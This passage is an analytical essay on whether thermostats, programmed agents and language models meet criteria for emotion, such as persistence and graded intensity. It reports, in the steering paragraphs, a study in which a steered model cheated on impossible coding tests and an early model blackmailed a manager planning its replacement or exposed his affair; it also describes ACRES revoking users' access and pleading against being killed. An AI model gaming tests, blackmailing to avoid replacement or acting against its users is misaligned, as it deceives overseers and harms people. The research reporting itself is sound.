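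The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts about what a heater, a fly and a mouse can do. They disagree only about which of those abilities a system needs before the word "emotion" applies. The choice still has consequences. LeDoux complains that scientists who described a circuit for freezing in flies as similar to "fear" circuits in mammals invited journalists to conclude that flies might consciously feel fear as we do. A researcher who accepts minimal emotion can avoid this by stating which conditions the fly meets whenever she calls it afraid, but readers then learn more from the conditions than from the word.

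## Applying the tests to thermostats, robots and language models

A machine is easier to judge than a fly because its program can usually be inspected. We can name the state and its stimulus, calculate how the state behaves and see which controller the machine contains, without having to rule out warm agar or wet feathers.

The heating controller with an integral term is the easiest case. Its register meets both criteria, persistence and graded intensity, but fails nearly all the further conditions. The controller can meet at most one of these, opposed responses, and only if it also runs an air conditioner.

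### Emotion variables that programmers write

Many programs contain a variable that a programmer has named "anger" or "mood". Picard (1997), in *Affective Computing*, an early book on emotion in computers, explains such variables by comparing an emotion to the sound of a bell. After a strike, the loudness is

y = a × e^(−bt)

where a sets the height of the response and b the speed of its decay. This is the leaky integrator again, with a time constant of 1/b. Strikes that come before the sound has died away add up. If the time constant is 2 minutes, four strikes of strength 1 at one-minute intervals bring the total to 2.2, more than a single strike of strength 2. Picard uses this to explain why many small annoyances can be more stressful than one large one.

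The bell analogy also explains how someone can stay angry for days when, according to many theorists, an emotion lasts only a minute or two. In Picard's example, a man called Bruno loses his job and drives to a bar, thinking about his wife and children. Each thought is a new stimulus, like another strike of the bell, so his anger lasts and grows even though the dismissal is over.

Bells and people both have limits, so Picard passes each event through an S-shaped function before it reaches the decaying store:

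y = g / (1 + e^(−(x − x0)/s)) + y0

Here x is the strength of the event, g the height of the curve, s its steepness, x0 the strength at its midpoint and y0 a vertical shift. Weak events have almost no effect, and very strong ones all have about the same effect. Mood is calculated separately, as a weighted sum of recent good events minus recent bad ones, including those too weak to cause an emotion. In one example, Picard sums the latest input and the three before it, with smaller weights for older ones. A bad event then affects the mood for only four steps, whereas a leaky store would keep a little of it after that.

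Mood in turn shifts x0. With g = 1, y0 = 0, s = 0.5 and x0 = 3, an annoyance of strength 2 produces a response of 0.12. If a hot day has put the person in a bad mood and lowered x0 to 2, the same annoyance produces 0.5. The heat changes the response to something unrelated, although it causes no emotion by itself. Picard's model therefore had graded intensity, valence, persistence and generalization seventeen years before Anderson and Adolphs published their list. Picard presents it as a qualitative sketch, because nobody had a reliable measure of how intense an emotion is or when it ends.

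ACRES, a program from the 1980s, expressed emotions without having these properties. It was an interface to a database and had a ranked list of concerns. Staying alive came first, followed by receiving fast, accurate and varied input, and then answering queries. It complained to users who typed slowly, and if they didn't improve, it withdrew their right to change the data and later their right to read it. When a user typed "kill", it responded with a plea for mercy. After one series of slow and repetitive commands, ACRES reported self-hatred at 89%, anger at 88% and disgust at 79%.

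In *Analysis of a model of emotions*, Moffat, Frijda and Phaf compared ACRES with thirteen requirements for a model of emotion. They judged that, despite the percentages, it failed the requirement that emotions should vary in intensity. They also noticed that the program could be angry one minute and happy the next. They thought this was partly because it had nothing like hormones, which change much more slowly than thoughts, but more because it had "virtually no memory". The two criteria can therefore exclude a machine that most users would find quite emotional.

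They wanted the program to remember its goal and check whether its actions had worked, so that an emotion would die down only when its cause was resolved, not simply decay more slowly. They also found that ACRES used only an arbitrary threshold on the ranked list to separate emotional concerns from others. They proposed that an emotion arises when the usual response to a need fails or seems likely to fail. On this view, hunger is only a motivation while food is easy to find, but it leads to anger, frustration or despair when the search fails.

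This is a better answer to the problem of hunger than listing it as an exception, but it has an odd consequence for heaters. A heater with integrator windup is at full power in a room that is still cold, so its usual response has failed, and it has no other response to try. A heater that then closed the blinds and sent for a repairman would come closer to meeting the proposal, and would not be hard to build.

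Programmers now routinely build persistence and graded intensity into their agents. In *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026), a simulated character's emotion holds its initial intensity for up to one simulated hour, depending on that intensity. It then drops by 0.15 every five time steps until it reaches a floor. If the floor is 0.1, an emotion of 0.3 reaches it in two drops and one of 0.6 in four. Doubling the intensity here doubles the number of drops, whereas in a leaky integrator it would add only a constant amount of time. In *Sentipolis* (2026), a judge scores simulated agents on whether irritation or warmth carries over between turns and builds up over repeated encounters. Under the rubric, "emotional amnesia" is a failure, and a grudge-holder should stay angry longer than a forgiving person.

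### Whether it matters who wrote the properties in

If a designer built persistence and graded intensity into a machine, finding them there is no evidence of emotion, because the machine would be about as likely to have them without emotion as with it (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

A state may be just as real if engineers designed it. An artificial pacemaker keeps a heart beating although engineers planned every pulse, and evolution also shaped the states of animals. The purpose the state was shaped for matters more. A mouse's fear persists because mice that stayed hidden for a while tended to survive, but a simulated character's anger persists because viewers would otherwise find it unconvincing. One can test for this difference by deleting the variable that stores the state and checking whether the machine does worse at anything besides seeming emotional.

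The evidence from such comparisons is limited. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave a language-model agent an emotion variable that follows a first-order equation. With the variable, the agent's expressed emotion recovered after hostile input. A version that recomputed emotion from scratch at every turn showed neither recovery nor hysteresis. This shows that the variable provides the memory, as its equation already implied, but not that the memory is useful to the agent.

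*Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that use emotion internally, without claiming that they feel anything. Some store emotionally important events in a channel that decays slowly and let the rest decay quickly. Their decay rate therefore depends on the stimulus, so they could fail the equal-peaks test for a single leaky integrator. One such design reached 89.3% accuracy on a dataset, against 80.0% without the emotional component. Another raised accuracy on a personality-imitation test from 0.375 to 0.500. These are real gains, but mostly on tasks about emotion or personality.

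Li and colleagues also describe iCub robots that move more cautiously as their batteries run down, although nobody programmed a state called anxiety. This caution arose from what the robot needs for its task, so it is better evidence of emotion than a variable labelled "anxiety". But it may depend only on the current charge, which would make it a graded reflex. An experimenter could recharge the battery mid-task and see whether the caution lasts.

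### A learning agent with a mood

Suppose that the learning program that pressed levers for food also keeps a running average of its prediction errors:

new mood = 0.9 × old mood + 0.1 × error

This resembles the part of the happiness equation that adds up prediction errors. Since the program already changes its stored value by a tenth of each error, both of its memories update at the same rate.

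A single unexpected reward of 1, from a lever that normally gives none, raises the mood to 0.1. The mood then declines because the average leaks. The agent also now expects slightly more from the lever than it gets, so each later attempt lowers the mood further. The mood reaches zero after nine more attempts, dips to about −0.015 and recovers. A reward of 2 doubles the mood at every step, so it still reaches zero after nine attempts. The response is persistent and graded in size, but the time it takes to first reach zero is not graded.

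If the lever gives a reward of 1 every time from now on, the mood rises to 0.39 after nine or ten rewards and then fades, reaching 0.03 after fifty. If the rewards then stop, it drops to −0.38. The mood therefore responds to changes in reward rather than to its level, as the bacterium's tumbling responds to changes in concentration.

This agent meets several further conditions. Its mood has valence, judged by the reward it works for. A reward of 1 produces a large error when the agent expects nothing and none when it expects 1, so its response depends on its expectations as well as the size of the reward. Its mood also generalizes if the agent tries unfamiliar levers only when that mood is above 0.2. The steady run of rewards from the first lever then makes it willing to explore others from the third reward until the twenty-fourth.

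A programmer wrote the averaging rule, but here the rule could help the agent. In an orchard where all the trees bear fruit in the same season, a run of good surprises at one tree is a reason to expect more from the others. An agent with a mood would then find food sooner than one without, and would pass the deletion test. The mood still responds only to new errors, so telling the agent that a broken lever now works would not improve its mood. The agent also has nothing of its own at stake unless its reward tracks its own upkeep.

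Developers also train language models with rewards, usually based on people's ratings of the replies. Li and colleagues point out that such a model learns which comforting phrases people rate highly, but not whether the phrases helped anyone. In ordinary use the model receives no rewards, so it computes no reward prediction errors and has no mood based on them. Any lasting state it has must depend on something else.

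### Where a language model could keep a lasting state

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. It writes a reply by adding the predicted token to the text and predicting again. The network's weights, which training has fixed, normally stay the same throughout a conversation. That leaves three places for a lasting state:

- The context window is the stretch of text that the model can take into account, including the user's messages and its own replies.
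- Activations are the numbers that the network computes from this text at each token. Systems usually keep some of them to save time, but the same text would produce the same numbers again.
- Stored memory consists of notes or files outside the network. Another program puts them back into the text later.

Without outside interference, the text determines everything in the activations. Similarly, a heater could have no register but log every temperature reading and add up the whole log each minute. It would behave exactly like the heater with a register. The heater has a persistent state if the log is part of it, but is a reflex with a very long input if the log is part of its surroundings.

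It is reasonable to count the text as part of the language model's system, because the model writes much of it and depends on all of it. But then the stimulus persists too, because an upsetting message stays in the window and the model processes it, or stored activations from it, each time it produces a token. Similarly, someone who stays upset while rereading a cruel letter every minute has not shown that the feeling outlasts the letter. The text also stays complete until it drops out of the window, unlike the contents of a leaky store, which fade, although the model may use the text less as the conversation moves on.

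An experimenter can test which text affects a language model's later replies by letting it answer an upsetting message, then replacing that message with a neutral one and leaving the answer in place. If later replies are still unusual, the model's own answer is causing the effect. This would be closer to persistence, because the original stimulus is gone. If the experimenter also replaces the answer and the model has no stored memory, no effect can remain. The experiment is impossible with an animal, because its past can't be edited.

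### What experiments on language models have found

Zhang and Zhong (2025) tested duration most directly, in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*. They gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, messages expressing one of six emotions or none, and let them write replies of up to 512 tokens. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify the message's emotion from the model's activations at a given point in the reply, and tested it up to 400 tokens in. The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

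The probe detects information about the user in the model's activations, which need not be an emotion of the model's. When the models had no special instructions, a classifier judged only 18% of Qwen3-4B's replies to angry messages, and 16% of LLaMA 3.2-3B's, to be angry. So the models seldom expressed anger, even though information about it lasted longest in their activations. A probe would also find signs of the user's sadness in any reply that stayed sympathetic. The user's original message also remained in the context window throughout.

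Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked the model to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged its activations over the stories for each word, and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result for each emotion was a vector, a direction in the space of activations. How far the activations at a given token point in that direction shows how strongly the emotion's concept is present there.

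The vectors' response to intensity depended on meaning. When a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, the "terrified" vector was stronger for a life-threatening dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg. The difference appeared only in the later layers of the network, which combine the number with its context. The user sounded happy in both messages, so the vector was responding to the danger and not the tone. In this respect the vector is better than the burglar alarm, whose designers had to list every sign of danger.

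Persistence was much weaker. Sofroniew and colleagues compared messages saying that a marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, followed by an identical sentence about an anniversary party. In the later layers, the "happy" vector still differed during the shared sentence, though mostly at a low level, and the difference was larger just before the reply. They concluded that the vectors are mainly "local", meaning they represent whichever emotion matters for the next few words. When a text mentioned a person again, that person's emotion became active again, which suggests that the model retrieves the emotion from the text rather than maintaining it continuously.

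The researchers also looked for a lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions, sometimes without showing it. On new dialogues of the same types, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers think any lasting state is either encoded nonlinearly or implicit in stored activations that the model can use when needed.

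The evidence that the vectors affect other behaviour comes from steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations while it works. The researchers gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against the "desperate" vector and about 70% when steered equally strongly towards it. With the "calm" vector, it cheated about 65% of the time when steered against it and 10% when steered towards it. In another test, an early version of the model learned that a manager who was about to have it replaced was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of trials without steering, 72% with moderate steering towards "desperate" and none with the same amount against.

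The effects are not always graded. Blackmail peaked at weak steering towards "angry" and then declined, because at high strengths the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to use as blackmail. Counting one behaviour can therefore mislead, as it can when an animal switches from freezing to fleeing. The text of the replies can also mislead, because steering towards "desperate" increased cheating without visible signs of desperation.

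*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering also changes behaviour in smaller models, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Some of the changes were side effects, such as Chinese words or emoji, which suggests that steering can push a model into conditions that no ordinary text would produce. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) found that success on a logic task rose slightly, from 54.5% at neutral valence to a peak of 57.1% at +3. At the extreme settings of +9 and −9, one model's outputs tended to become unstable.

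Steering shows that a vector can influence unrelated behaviour, but generalization also requires that a state set off by one stimulus change the response to another. An experimenter could give a model distressing news about a pet and then an impossible programming task, and see whether it cheats more than after neutral news. Steering throughout a test can't show whether a state persists, because the experimenter supplies the state at every token. An experimenter could instead steer a model for 100 tokens, stop, and measure its activations and behaviour over the next thousand, which would be the equivalent of Vinograd and colleagues' laser pulses.

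In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that Claude's emotion vectors fall short of emotion. They hold that an emotion interprets a situation and also reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, for longer than a reflex lasts but not as long as a mood. They accept that Claude detects emotional significance, but argue that each step of its computation has a fixed structure and that its emotion representations influence the output as any other feature of the text would. They think a stable vector for fear looks more like knowledge of the concept than fear itself, because human brain activity varies considerably between instances of the same emotion.

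Goldenberg and Gross's demand for a sustained effect on several processes is reasonable, and nobody has shown one in a language model. Their point about fixed structure is less convincing, because a brain's wiring also changes little during a minute of fear, and the attention that a language model gives to each earlier word already depends on the text. Researchers could measure whether frightening text narrows that attention. Goldenberg and Gross also accept that a group can have a collective fear, spread across its members, that narrows the group's attention for a whole episode. Such a fear presumably lasts partly because people keep talking and writing to one another about it. If these messages can help sustain a group's emotion, text that a model writes and rereads can't be ruled out simply because it is text.

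### Borotschnig's minimal core

Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, also looks to how a system works and not to what it is made of, but specifies the parts in more detail. The paper asks whether a machine could have emotion-like control without the features that major theories associate with consciousness. To make the question precise, it lists eight requirements for emotion-like control:

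- A1: The system sorts situations into categories and chooses a broad policy, such as "approach" or "flee", before a particular action.
- A2: Unmet needs produce drives with graded urgency, and feelings-like signals with valence and intensity.
- A3: Stored episodes from similar situations supply a hunch about how good or bad this one is and what to do, without the details of what happened.
- A4: The system combines the signals from needs and memory.
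- A5: It turns the chosen policy into an action that suits the situation.
- A6: It acts and observes the result.
- A7: It judges whether the action worked, for example by whether its needs are better met.
- A8: It stores the episode for later use.

Graded intensity is part of A2, but persistence is not on the list. In Borotschnig's example program, the system recalculates its affective state at every step from its present needs and the episodes it retrieves. If the three most similar episodes have valences of −0.8, −0.6 and 0.2, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the signal from memory is −0.54. When the situation changes, the program retrieves different episodes and the signal can vanish at once. The stored record lasts, but it affects behaviour only when something similar happens again. This is closer to the language model's retrieval of an earlier emotion than to the slow decline in the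 mouse's hypothalamus.

Borotschnig uses A1 to A8 to decide what counts as emotion-like, so a controller that lacks them does not qualify, however complicated it is. The criteria exclude the heater, a variable merely named "fear", and simple vehicles whose sensors directly drive their motors. They also exclude programs that choose actions by some other kind of optimisation or deliberation. They may exclude too much, because an animal with fixed responses to predators and no store of past episodes would fail A3 and A8. A mouse meeting its first owl would not fail them, because the design lets needs supply the whole signal when there is no relevant memory.

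The criteria also admit a program that runs a twenty-step loop. Borotschnig accepts this and does not claim that A1 to A8 are sufficient for human emotion, which includes feeling, reflecting on feelings and making them part of one's self-image. Borotschnig proposes the criteria as a minimal core that a system should have before anyone calls it emotion-like. The triviality objection does not apply to them as necessary conditions, but their weak point is that they require episodic memory.

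### The four cases compared

The table gives the results for the heater, an agent with Picard's emotion and mood variables, the learning agent with a mood, and a language model without stored memory.

| Condition | Integral heater | Programmed emotions | Learning agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Yes | Yes, by design | Yes | Only through text it still has |
| Graded intensity | Yes | Yes, up to a ceiling | In size, less so in duration | Often, but not for every behaviour |
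| Valence | Opposed responses only | Yes, by the programmer's labels | Yes, by its reward | Yes, in its stated preferences |
| Generalization | No | Yes, through mood | Yes, if mood affects other choices | Under steering |
| Many causes and effects | No | Yes | Yes, with several rewards and choices | Yes |
| Control of other processes | No | Yes, mood shifts thresholds | Yes, if mood sets exploration | Not shown |
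| Response to meaning | No | Only as programmed | Partly, through expectations | Yes |
| Learned value | No | No | Yes | From training |
| Stakes for itself | No | No | Only if reward tracks its upkeep | None shown |
| Conscious feeling | Assumed absent | Assumed absent | Assumed absent | Unknown |
| Borotschnig's A1 to A8 | No | Some | Some | No, since it has no needs |

The entry for valence in the language model is based on another experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's Elo rating by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303.

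The columns are easy to combine. The agent in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior* already joins a language model to a variable that rises and decays, much like Picard's bell. If that variable affected all the agent's work, the agent would have a persistent, graded state with valence and generalization, along with a language model's grasp of what events mean. A programmer could add the variable in an afternoon, so persistence is the easiest entry to change in the language model's column. Giving the agent a stake in its own survival would take more work, and no change to the program would settle whether it feels anything.
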